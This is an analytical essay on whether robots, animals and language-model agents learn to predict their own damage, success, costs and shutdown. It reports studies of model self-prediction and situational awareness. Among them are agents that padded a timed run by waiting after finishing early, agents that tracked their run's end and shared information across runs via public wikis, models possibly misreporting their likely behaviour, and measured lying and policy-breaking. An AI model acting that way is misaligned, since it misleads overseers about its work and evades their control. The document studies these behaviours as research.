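Training can select for caution about fatal events if the training process outlives the agents and records those events. When the evolution strategy tests a policy that performs badly, it discards that policy and keeps searching, so the search learns from the failure even if the agent could not. A fleet of robots could learn in the same way by sharing one table, as long as each robot's last action reached the table before the robot was lost. Engineers can also let a learner fall off simulated cliffs and then copy its table into a real robot, which would avoid the edge without ever having fallen.

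The learners' caution is narrow. Langlois and Everitt encoded each learner's position and whether it had drunk the whisky as a single number. A drunk learner therefore always used a different row of its table from a sober one, but nothing marked that row as describing drunkenness. A real agent with a damaged processor or a lost limb might have no number that tracks the damage. A table also doesn't carry over to new dangers. A walker that has fallen off one cliff 150 times has no values for the squares beside a different cliff.

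## What robots and animals learn about their own bodies

Engineers can restart a simulated walking robot after every fall, but a physical robot that loses part of a leg has to keep working without it. Roboticists have built robots that recover from such damage, which differ in how much they learn about it and in how much their designers programmed in beforehand.

### A robot that works out its own shape

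In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with no built-in model of its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its body. Its software could consider any flat arrangement of eight limbs, such as a long chain or a body with four two-part legs, and the robot found the right one by experiment.

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
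2. It searches for 15 models of its body that would explain the record.
3. It looks for the movement on which these models disagree most.
4. It makes that movement, adds the result to the record and improves the models.
5. After 16 rounds, it takes the most accurate model and uses it to search for a way of walking forward.

Suppose three models of the robot's body remain. They predict tilts of 10, 11 and 10 degrees if the robot lifts a front leg, and 2, 15 and 30 degrees if it swings a back leg. The robot would learn almost nothing from lifting the front leg, so it swings the back leg. Disagreement between the models is a substitute for the value of information, and it takes less computation because the robot doesn't have to work out how each result would change its plans.

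The team then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot kept the arrangement of limbs it had already inferred and changed only the limb lengths in its model until the model fitted its new movements. It used the corrected model to work out a different gait and moved forward again, though not exactly as the model predicted.

Two simpler methods served as baselines. One made 16 random movements and built its models from all the data at once. The other alternated between moving and modelling but chose its movements at random. All three methods used about the same amount of computation, and the team ran each one 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it.

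| Method | Runs that found the right arrangement | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements, alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| Most informative movements | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |

The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, so an error of 5.6 cm is large. Choosing informative movements clearly helped, but the robot still got its own shape wrong in more than half of the runs, and it had no direct way to detect this. Its best indicator was the disagreement among its models, which correlated only moderately with their true error.

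The motivation claim is that planners will spend time learning about themselves. This robot spends its time that way, but only because its program makes it do so. The reason for using so few movements also came from its engineers. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't recover by making hundreds of thousands of trial movements, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff." The robot's models include limbs and lengths, but not cliffs or any condition in which the robot stops working. Its rule would therefore select the most informative movement even if that movement might snap another leg.

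### Recovery without a diagnosis

A robot can recover from damage without finding out what is wrong. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits and the speed each should reach. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 15,625 combinations. They searched in simulation for the fastest gait of each kind, trying 40 million gaits over about two weeks.

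When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries the gait that looks most promising, measures its speed and corrects the map. After one test, and if we ignore measurement errors, the correction for any other gait x is

new estimate for x = old estimate for x + c × (measured speed − predicted speed)

The value of c ranges from almost 0 for a very different gait to 1 for the gait the robot just tested. Suppose the map predicted 0.30 metres per second and the robot managed only 0.05. The estimate for a similar gait, with c = 0.8, falls from 0.28 to 0.08. The estimate for a very different gait, with c = 0.1, falls only from 0.25 to about 0.23, so the robot would do better to try that gait next. The robot also considers how uncertain each estimate is when choosing. It stops when a gait it has tested reaches 90% of the best speed it still expects from any gait.

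With one leg missing, the robot walked at 0.04 metres per second using a standard hand-designed gait and at 0.21 using the gait it found. Across four kinds of leg damage, it typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a new gait.

The map is a self-model because it predicts how fast the robot will walk, but it has no entry for a missing leg. After the team removed the middle left leg, the fast gaits left on the map included some that barely used that leg. An engineer might infer the injury from this, but the robot doesn't need to. The same procedure also finds good gaits for an intact robot on a slope, without distinguishing the slope from a broken leg. The selection theorems allow for this kind of memory, which leads to the right action without identifying whether the cause is inside or outside the agent.

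So a machine can adapt well to an injury without understanding it. But the robot did rely on a model of its body, because the two weeks of simulation used a model of the intact robot. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that methods which skip the diagnosis often depend on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulated one. Self-modelling can cope with much larger changes, and it lets the robot keep using general-purpose methods of control and navigation. We therefore expect a diagnosis to help more when the damage is severe or strange, just as knowing about water helps the delivery robot more on a route it has never taken.

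Both approaches are still in use. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (Farghdani and Chhabra, 2025) presents a self-modelling method that finds new gaits after partial or complete loss of legs, without prior training. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) describes a robot that starts from stored behaviour and begins each trial in whatever position the last one left it. This is closer to the situation of a real damaged robot, because a failed trial can leave it in a worse position for the next one.

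### Robots that watch themselves

More recent self-models use cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, filmed a robot arm with four joints as it moved through its whole range. The arm's model takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and predicts whether the arm would fill that point and whether the camera would see it there. The software checks many points to draw the picture the camera should take, then compares it with the real picture and adjusts the model to reduce the difference, so nobody has to enter the arm's measurements.

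The arm can use the model to plan. In one test it steered its tip along a spiral, and in another it moved around obstacles by rejecting any position in which its predicted body overlapped one. The researchers supplied the obstacles' positions and sizes.

To imitate damage from an overload, the researchers replaced one of the arm's links with a bent, 3D-printed one. The damage was detectable because the camera's pictures no longer matched the predicted ones. Further training on new pictures made the model match the arm again.

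However, the arm couldn't learn from this what bends a link, because it never lifted the excessive load. Its model can represent a straight arm or a bent one, but not the event that bends it. A planner using the model could avoid hitting a wall but still pick up something heavy enough to bend the arm.

The researchers also decided what counted as the arm's body by painting it black and blue and using software to remove everything else from the pictures. The model therefore covers only the painted parts that move, and doesn't identify which object does the arm's computing. Even if that computer were in view of the camera, the software would treat it as background.

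Later work has made such models more detailed. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a model that reproduces a robot's surface texture as well as its shape, and infers the sizes of the robot's segments and the order in which they connect. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) describes one that learns the axes along which a robot's joints move, for use in control. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) addresses the related problem of telling one's own body from another's, by matching what a humanoid robot senses of its own posture with what it sees. A robot with this ability is better placed to apply what happens to other robots to itself, but it would also need to know that other robots can break.

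### Training on bodies that fail

According to the selection claim, training will produce self-knowledge. These robots don't test that claim, because their designers built the self-models in. A better test is whether an ordinary controller learns through training to allow for its own body. *LocoFormer* (2025) reports a single controller for many legged and wheeled robots. It uses a long record of recent experience to adapt to the body it is controlling. This ability emerged from large-scale training on varied bodies. The theorem about memory in several environments would lead us to expect this, because a controller that has to walk well in many bodies must somehow register which kind it is in.

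The variety seems to be essential. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compares controllers for a four-legged robot, some with a built-in representation of how its parts connect. Controllers trained only on healthy robots had survival rates of 57 to 70% when the motors were failing. The built-in representation made no consistent difference, and one of the networks without it earned the highest reward. Knowing how one's parts connect evidently doesn't include knowing that they can fail, and the controllers didn't learn this from training in which nothing failed.

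Engineers can also train a robot specifically to protect itself. *SafeFall* (2025) presents software for humanoid robots in which one network predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. A second network then takes over and moves the body to reduce damage from the landing. In tests, a full-sized humanoid sustained much less damage than in unprotected falls.

Engineers give a falling robot its apparent aim of self-preservation through a reward that penalises damage to the hardware. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why this reward shouldn't just copy human priorities. A falling person protects the head first and may sacrifice an arm, which can heal. A commercial robot can't heal, and a broken wrist or a broken knee will put it out of service, so its owners want to protect every part. The robot learns how to fall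 well, but which parts it tries to protect depends on the cost of repairs.

### A drone that plans around its wing

Some planners represent their own destruction. Aerospace engineers have worked for years on what they call self-aware vehicles. In *Multifidelity DDDAS Methods with Application to a Self-aware Aerospace Vehicle*, Allaire, Kordonowy and colleagues describe a drone that senses the state of its structure during flight and replans its mission accordingly.

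Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020), in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, develop the idea with a digital twin, a computer model that engineers keep matched to one particular aircraft. They measured the wings of a real drone in a laboratory, then simulated a mission. In the simulation, 24 strain gauges measure how much a wing stretches, and the twin uses the readings to estimate how much stiffness two regions of the wing have lost. At each turn the planner can bank steeply, which is faster but loads the wing with three times the drone's weight, or gently, which loads it with twice the weight. Its reward is higher the further the strain stays below a limit the engineers set, and includes a small bonus for steep turns.

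The resulting plan had the drone turn steeply until the first region had lost 60% of its stiffness, and gently after that. In the simulated mission, the drone switched to gentle turns within two time steps of when the true damage required it. The plan ignored the second region because the twin's calculations showed that it hardly affected the wing's strength.

Tezzele, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins*, add the possibility of a crash. They write the drone's task as

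¬C U G

which means "do not crash until you reach the goal". Damage goes up in levels. On each turn the wing either stays at its present level or, with probability q, gets one level worse, and the worst level is an absorbing state. The drone starts with a rough estimate of q for each kind of turn and corrects it during the flight. For steep turns, for example, the most likely value might be 5% at first. If 3 of the next 20 steep turns cause damage, it rises to 10%.

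A simplified example shows why the length of the mission matters. Suppose the wing is three levels from failure, and q is 10% for steep turns and 3% for gentle ones. Over 10 turns, the wing has about a 7% chance of failing if every turn is steep and a 0.3% chance if every turn is gentle. Over 40 turns, the chances rise to about 78% and 12%. A drone might reasonably take steep turns on a short mission, but on a long one they would probably break its wing.

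No agent can learn from its own destruction, so the drone learns q from minor damage that it survives. Its designers assume that the last step to failure is as likely as the earlier ones. If a badly weakened wing is more likely to fail than they assume, the drone will underestimate its chance of failure, and its own experience can't correct the error.

The drone's planning software also predicts its own behaviour. To forecast the state of the wing 30 steps ahead, it has to forecast which turns the drone will take, and those turns depend on the wing's state at the time. This planner has to model the drone's body to predict its own behaviour because the engineers made the choice of turn depend on the wing's health and gave the planner both variables from the start.

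| Machine | What it predicts about itself | Does it represent its own end? | Where the variables came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Its shape, and from that its movements | No | Designers chose limbs and lengths, and the robot found their values |
| Six-legged robot | How fast each gait will be | No | Designers chose how to sort and score gaits, and simulation and trials filled in the speeds |
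| Arm with a camera | Which points its body will fill | No | Designers marked out the body, and training found its shape |
| Falling humanoid | Whether it can still prevent a fall | No | Designers defined damage, and training found the warning signs |
| Drone with a crash state | Its later turns, the state of its wing and a crash | Yes, as an absorbing state | Designers supplied all three, and flight data corrected the chance of damage |

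Even the drone lacks knowledge of physical vulnerability as defined at the beginning. Its model heavily penalizes a wing crashing but does not represent that the crash would also destroy the planner choosing the turns. The planner would work the same way from a computer on the ground.

### What animals know about injury and death

No designer gave animals a crash state, but natural selection has favoured those that avoided injury. Cully and colleagues note that injured animals learn by trial and error, such as by finding which limp hurts least. A limping dog doesn't need to know which bone it has broken, any more than the six-legged robot needs to know which leg it has lost. Much of the dog's learning relies on pain, which the arguments about AIXI considered as a substitute for understanding.

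Recognising one's own body is a rarer ability. Hu and colleagues cite the mirror test, which only a few species pass, among them humans, chimpanzees and orangutans. Most primates keep treating their reflection as another animal, however long they live with a mirror. Yet they climb and leap without constantly hurting themselves, so an animal can control its body skilfully without being able to recognise its reflection.

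Some behaviour that looks like an understanding of death requires none. Ants can tell from its chemicals that another ant is dead, but according to Science Friday they have no concept of death. Many animals avoid corpses because the smell or appearance disgusts them, an aversion that the philosopher Susana Monsó (2021) describes in *What animals think of death* as hard-wired and protective. An opossum plays dead when a predator threatens it, but according to Undark's *Book Review* (2025) of Monsó's book on the subject, it probably doesn't understand that it is doing so. Natural selection has produced a response that can be life-saving even though the opossum doesn't know why it works.

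The main disagreement is about how many animals also have a concept of death. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* (Monsó, 2019) argues that the concept comes in degrees, and that an animal has a minimal version if it first expects a dead individual to behave like a living one, then grasps that the individual no longer functions and never will again. Monsó thinks this is fairly easy to learn and probably widespread. She rejects the common assumption that only humans have the concept, which several philosophers have used to argue that killing an animal painlessly harms it less than it would harm a person, or not at all. The evidence is thin, though, and Monsó told UChicago News that there is "surprisingly little literature" on the question.

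Monsó's minimal concept of death is about other individuals, so a chimpanzee could understand that a dead companion will never move again without concluding that the same could happen to itself. The drone, by contrast, represents its own irreversible failure but not anyone else's. Monsó credits animals with more than most people do, but even she suggests that only humans may know that their own death is inevitable. To protect itself, though, a planner only needs to know that it could die, and an animal might know this without realising that it cannot live forever.

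## How well language models predict their own behaviour, success and costs

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Unlike with a dog or a robot arm, researchers can ask a language model what it would do in an unfamiliar situation, then put it in that situation and check. Many models now also work as agents, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser over many steps, so they have to plan. Language models are therefore a good test of whether capable systems learn to predict their own behaviour.

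Unlike the delivery robot, which keeps a log, a language model normally starts each task without a record of earlier ones, so it has to base its forecasts on its training and the text in its context.

### Calibration and discrimination

A planner needs its forecasts to be more than **calibrated**, which means that things happen as often as it predicts. For example, a calibrated planner should complete 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success.

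Suppose two agents can complete the same four of ten tasks. Agent A forecasts a 40% chance of success on every task. Agent B forecasts 90% for the four it can complete and 70% for the other six. A's average forecast matches its success rate, while B's average is 78%, so B is overconfident by 38 points. But only B's forecasts distinguish the tasks it can complete from those it can't. Researchers call this ability discrimination and often measure it by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and B scores a perfect 1.

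If each success earns a dollar and each failure loses one, an agent should accept only tasks with more than a 50% chance of success. A declines every task and earns nothing, while B accepts every task and loses two dollars. If B subtracted 30 points from each forecast, it would accept only the four tasks it can complete and earn four dollars. Anyone with a record of B's results could make this correction, but no correction of this kind would help A.

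### Predicting its own actions

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows anything about its behaviour that an outsider couldn't learn from examples. They fine-tuned (further trained) a model on a record of how it had answered various prompts. They trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked both to predict properties of the first model's answers to new prompts. The first model's predictions were more accurate, and they concluded that it had "privileged access" to facts about itself.

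Later work has made this conclusion doubtful. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites an objection from other researchers, who found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, so it should be its own best predictor even without looking inward. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but thinks this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

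*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the same kind of comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. Training helped a lot, but each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. Larger models might do better.

Another test used temperature, a setting outside the neural network that controls how randomly the system picks each token. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), four models wrote sentences at low or high temperatures and judged which setting had produced them, and other models judged the same sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the models relied on the style of the text. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever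 the true setting was. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

The best-known contrary result comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then describe it, according to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A model trained to write insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

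Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change is enough to make a language model able to report its own trained behaviour. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the trained behaviour. The ability was specific to each domain, with separate representations for different tasks, so a model can learn to report one behaviour without acquiring a general model of itself.

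A planner needs to know how often it will do something in various circumstances. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this ability in language models with nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. One evaluation measures how often a model gives in, on each exam subject, when a user disputes its correct answers. They studied six small and medium-sized models and three of the most capable ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning.

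They compared each forecast with the measured rates by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself, given only the kind of situation | 0.04 |
| The same model's description of AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's description of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
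| Its description of AI agents in general, given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' descriptions of themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' forecasts evidently reflected how AI assistants behave in general, but hardly anything specific to the model making them. When the models had seen the questions, their forecasts correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general clearly lowered the forecasts of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points.

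These results partly depend on how much the models differed from one another. They found nearly the same exam subjects difficult, so a model could predict which subjects it would find hard from what models generally find hard. They differed much more in how they followed policies, so a model's failure to predict its own behaviour there is better evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

The main alternative explanation is that models are unwilling to report their likely behaviour accurately. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject, which could be a trained denial. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to address this but couldn't fully separate ignorance from misreporting. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models asked how firmly they would follow a rule. The models committed strongly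 in every run but broke the rule under pressure in 3 to 6% of runs.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

### Predicting its own success

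Research on how well language models predict their own performance began with factual knowledge. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were well calibrated when judging their own answers, and that models could learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Later studies of practical tasks almost always found that models were overconfident.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning to stop them from solving a task before giving an estimate, and this may have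 made the estimates worse.

They also gave ten models 499 longer software repairs and asked for a new estimate after each tool use. Four of the models had reasoning switched on, but it didn't improve their estimates. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. They asked for estimates when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and again when it was finished.

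| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence estimates fell by similar amounts during successful and failed repairs, so the drop wasn't a sign that the agents had noticed their mistakes. Confidence rose again once there was a finished repair that looked plausible. The GPT and Claude estimates had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 before the work began and only 0.58 and 0.55 after it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

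Kaddour and colleagues took their estimates from a separate agent that ran on the same model and inspected work it had not done. They therefore measured how well a model judges an agent like itself. This may be why their Claude model became less confident during the work while Barkan's became more confident.

For long tasks, it is also hard to tell whether an agent has foreseen anything. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score that pools forecasts from all stages mixes foresight with the difficulty of the tasks and how far the agent has got. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check for one such problem, which affects methods that multiply an agent's confidence at every step to score the whole run. The researchers replaced the real confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1. The product then averages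 about 3% after five steps and one in a million after twenty, so it mostly reflects the length of the run. If long runs fail more often, even these random numbers will seem to predict failure.

### Predicting its own costs

An agent uses tokens at every step because it reads and writes text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 software repairs. The agents could inspect the code first but not start the repair. The researchers collected three forecasts for each task and compared them with four actual runs.

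The correlation between forecast and actual token use was at most 0.39, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when predicting how much text it would write. Every model underestimated its token use, especially for the text it would have to read. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, so starting the task without a forecast would usually have been better. Random variation limits how accurate any forecast could be, because the run of a task that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

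*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts of their own token use with those of a small statistical program trained on records of earlier runs. When GPT-5.4 repaired software, its forecasts at the start were wrong by 152,000 tokens on average, and the program's by 144,000. Once work was under way, the average errors were 126,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 80,000 for the program. On a set of tasks that they ran many times, the researchers also compared ranges meant to contain the actual token use 90% of the time. At the start of a task, the agents' ranges contained it 53% of the time and the program's 82%.

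The agent therefore predicted nearly as well as the program before starting the task, but it made much less use of what it learned while working. The program needed only a log, not access to the model's internal workings.

Time forecasts err in the opposite direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 222 tasks to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and to Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In separate runs, they asked the agent for a time forecast, let it work with no set duration, or told it to work for a set time.

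| | Sol | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical error | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Runs within 5% of a set time | 39% | 63% | 4% |

Astra was by far the best at working for a set time, but its forecasts were no better than Fable's. It could check a clock while it worked, but forecasting requires knowing in advance how long a task will take. Even when Astra ended on time, it may not have worked for the whole period. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it seemed to finish early and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

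Agents estimated how long a task had taken more accurately after finishing it, as long as the record included timestamps or similar clues. Sol's estimates for finished tasks were typically off by only 7%, but by a factor of more than five after the researchers removed those clues. Sol had been relying on them and had no other reliable way to estimate duration.

This study's main weakness is that each agent did each task only once under each condition, and the agents' speed depended on the service running them. But *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) also supports the conclusion that models estimate time poorly. Given pairs of tasks where the one that looked more complex wasn't necessarily slower, models picked the slower task no more often than chance, and sometimes less often.

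### More capable models and longer tasks

If planning ability creates pressure for self-prediction, more capable models should predict themselves better. The evidence is mixed.

Newer or larger models predicted themselves better in some comparisons. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones on Barkan's short tasks, and newer Claude Sonnet models forecast their token use better in Bai's study. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which used command-line tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, compared with 22 and 38 points for two much smaller models.

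However, Barkan and colleagues found no such trend among the Llama and GPT models. Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable difference in self-description between small models and the most capable ones, though they couldn't rule out a modest one. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could estimate their remaining budget in four environments. Stronger agents tended to do better, but the correlation was only about 0.35, which is weak evidence of a trend with so few agents.

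These comparisons also can't show why a model improved. A newer model may have read more text about AI agents, or its developers may have trained it to express doubt. Blandfort and Pawar found that better forecasts from capable models came from understanding the questions and AI assistants in general, since the same models also became better at predicting other models.

Forecasts don't seem to improve on longer tasks either. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average and succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence was a weak predictor of which runs would fail until near the end, when it became much more informative. In *AgentTime*, the typical proportional error in the time forecasts changed little as tasks became longer.

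But a long test isn't the same as a long planning horizon. Testing the selection claim would require training similar agents on short and long tasks and then comparing how well they predict themselves, which none of these studies did.

### Does better self-prediction improve planning?

Barkan and colleagues came closest to testing this. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, each of which paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The model had about a 50% chance of completing each one, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers repeated the experiment with 512 different series.

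Some models learned from this log. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned almost nothing. All the models made roughly sensible choices given their own estimates, so they lost money because those estimates were too high. This supports the value claim, which earlier sections derived by calculation.

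Sonnet's profit rose as it became a little less confident and much more cautious. Its AUROC didn't improve, so the gain didn't come from getting better at telling which contracts it could complete. An agent that had learned nothing new about its abilities could also profit from being more cautious, if its estimates already contained some useful information.

An agent's confidence can also affect its decisions even when it is inaccurate. In *Nudgeability* (2026), models could either answer a question themselves or pass it to a tool. Without intervention, they usually passed along a slightly larger share of the questions they would have got wrong than of those they would have got right. Researchers then inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into the models' reasoning. This changed many of the decisions, but the changes had little to do with whether the model could answer the question.

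Training can improve calibration without making an agent more successful. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, reports that its training method greatly reduced calibration error while task performance stayed competitive. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% when agents had to report their uncertainty in more detail. Writing the reports may have distracted the agents, so the drop doesn't show that self-knowledge is harmful.

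Forecasts can be useful to whoever controls the agent. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs, setting budgets from their program's forecasts used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs finished. However, a separate program made the forecasts, so the agent didn't need the knowledge behind them.

### Are language models self-predictors by construction?

Some writers on AI agency argued in 2026 that language models are bound to model themselves. Their reasoning is roughly as follows.

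1. A language model learns to predict the next token.
2. When it works as an agent, each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads next, and some tokens run commands. Its predictions are therefore also its actions.
3. To predict what comes later, it has to anticipate what it will do itself.
4. Developers train it to meet people's expectations, so it also has to represent what people expect of it.

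On this view, an action is a prediction that comes true because the system makes it. If an agent predicts that it will open a file, the prediction leads it to open the file.

The third step is the weak one. At each point, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are its policy, but having a policy is different from having a model of that policy. The probabilities also may not match how often the system picks each token, because that depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. With the same network output, the system picks "yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 67% at 2.

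The gap is larger over a whole task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, and one mistake ruins the result, it will succeed only 37% of the time. It can produce every step without calculating that figure. Blandfort and Pawar give a similar explanation for their results. The network may represent a single answer while producing it, but no single pass through the network represents how often the model behaves in a certain way across many situations.

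An agent could try to improve its predictions by simulating itself. Blandfort and Pawar did something like this by generating situations similar to the real tests and recording what the model did. Its behaviour in these situations had an average correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the real tests, although the correlation reached 0.56 in an evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents. So even running the model gives poor predictions if the generated situations aren't close enough to the real ones.

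The fourth step is more convincing and fits the evidence rather well. A model trained to meet people's expectations of AI assistants might well learn how assistants are supposed to behave and describe itself in those flattering terms. Its description would then reflect its role and be a poor guide to where it will fail.

### Do agents look for this knowledge unprompted?

In nearly all these experiments, researchers asked for the forecast. Some agents then worked to find information about themselves. In *AgentTime*, many searched their own records for clock readings when asked how long they had worked. But answering a question well isn't evidence that an agent would have looked for the information without being asked.

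Agents' unprompted behaviour mostly counts against the motivation claim. Lin and colleagues found that leading agents kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed when they should have warned the user. Bai and colleagues saw agents repeatedly reopen and edit the same files in their most expensive runs, and suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve. Even without one, an agent that wanted to know its limits could have stopped to check its progress.

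Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite one report of the opposite, a public investigation by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues (2026) of agents believed to come from internal runs at OpenAI. The agents reportedly used an external "heartbeat" (in computing, usually a regular signal that a program is still running) to find out when their runs would end. They also reportedly used public wikis to share information between runs, which could give them something like the delivery robot's log.

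If the report is right, these agents sought knowledge about themselves, but the report doesn't establish why. An agent with unfinished work has a reason to find out how much time is left, just as the delivery robot has a reason to check its charge. The agent could treat the end of the run as a deadline without knowing anything about the computer that will stop.

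## What language-model agents know about their hardware and their shutdown

Large language models can explain that they are programs running on computers that people can switch off. In words, at least, they know far more about this than the delivery robot or AIXI. It is less clear whether they use this knowledge when they act, and whether they have it because they plan or because it was in their training text.

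Stopping a language-model agent can mean several things, because its parts are usually in different places.

| What ends | What the agent loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The text it was working from and its chance to finish the task | The weights and all other runs |
| The container, an isolated software environment where its commands take effect | Its files and its ability to act | The network that chooses its actions |
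| The servers that run the network | Every run on those servers | The weights, if there is a copy elsewhere |
| Every copy of the weights | The model itself | Records of what it did |

A model's text about its own shutdown could refer to any of these. Only the loss of the servers closely resembles the burst pipe in the basement that would stop the delivery robot's planner.

### Tests of situational awareness

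Researchers use the term **situational awareness** for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether a model knows about itself, can infer its current situation, and can act on both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one kind of question, in which the prompt contains one instruction for AIs and another for everyone else. For example, the instruction might be to reply in German if you are an AI and in English if you aren't.

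This is harder than answering "Are you an AI?", because the model has to apply the fact to itself without being asked. But it can do so using only the label "AI", which developers train assistants to apply to themselves. A model could learn to use that label without connecting it to anything in its training data about servers or power cuts.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. At the first, a model can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell a test from real use; at the third, it understands how its developers trained it; and at the fourth, it reasons about how its outputs will affect its future existence, modification or deployment. At the fifth, it predicts its own behaviour and models the limits of its reasoning. According to the paper, leading models reliably identify themselves as AIs but are only beginning to tell tests from real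 use.

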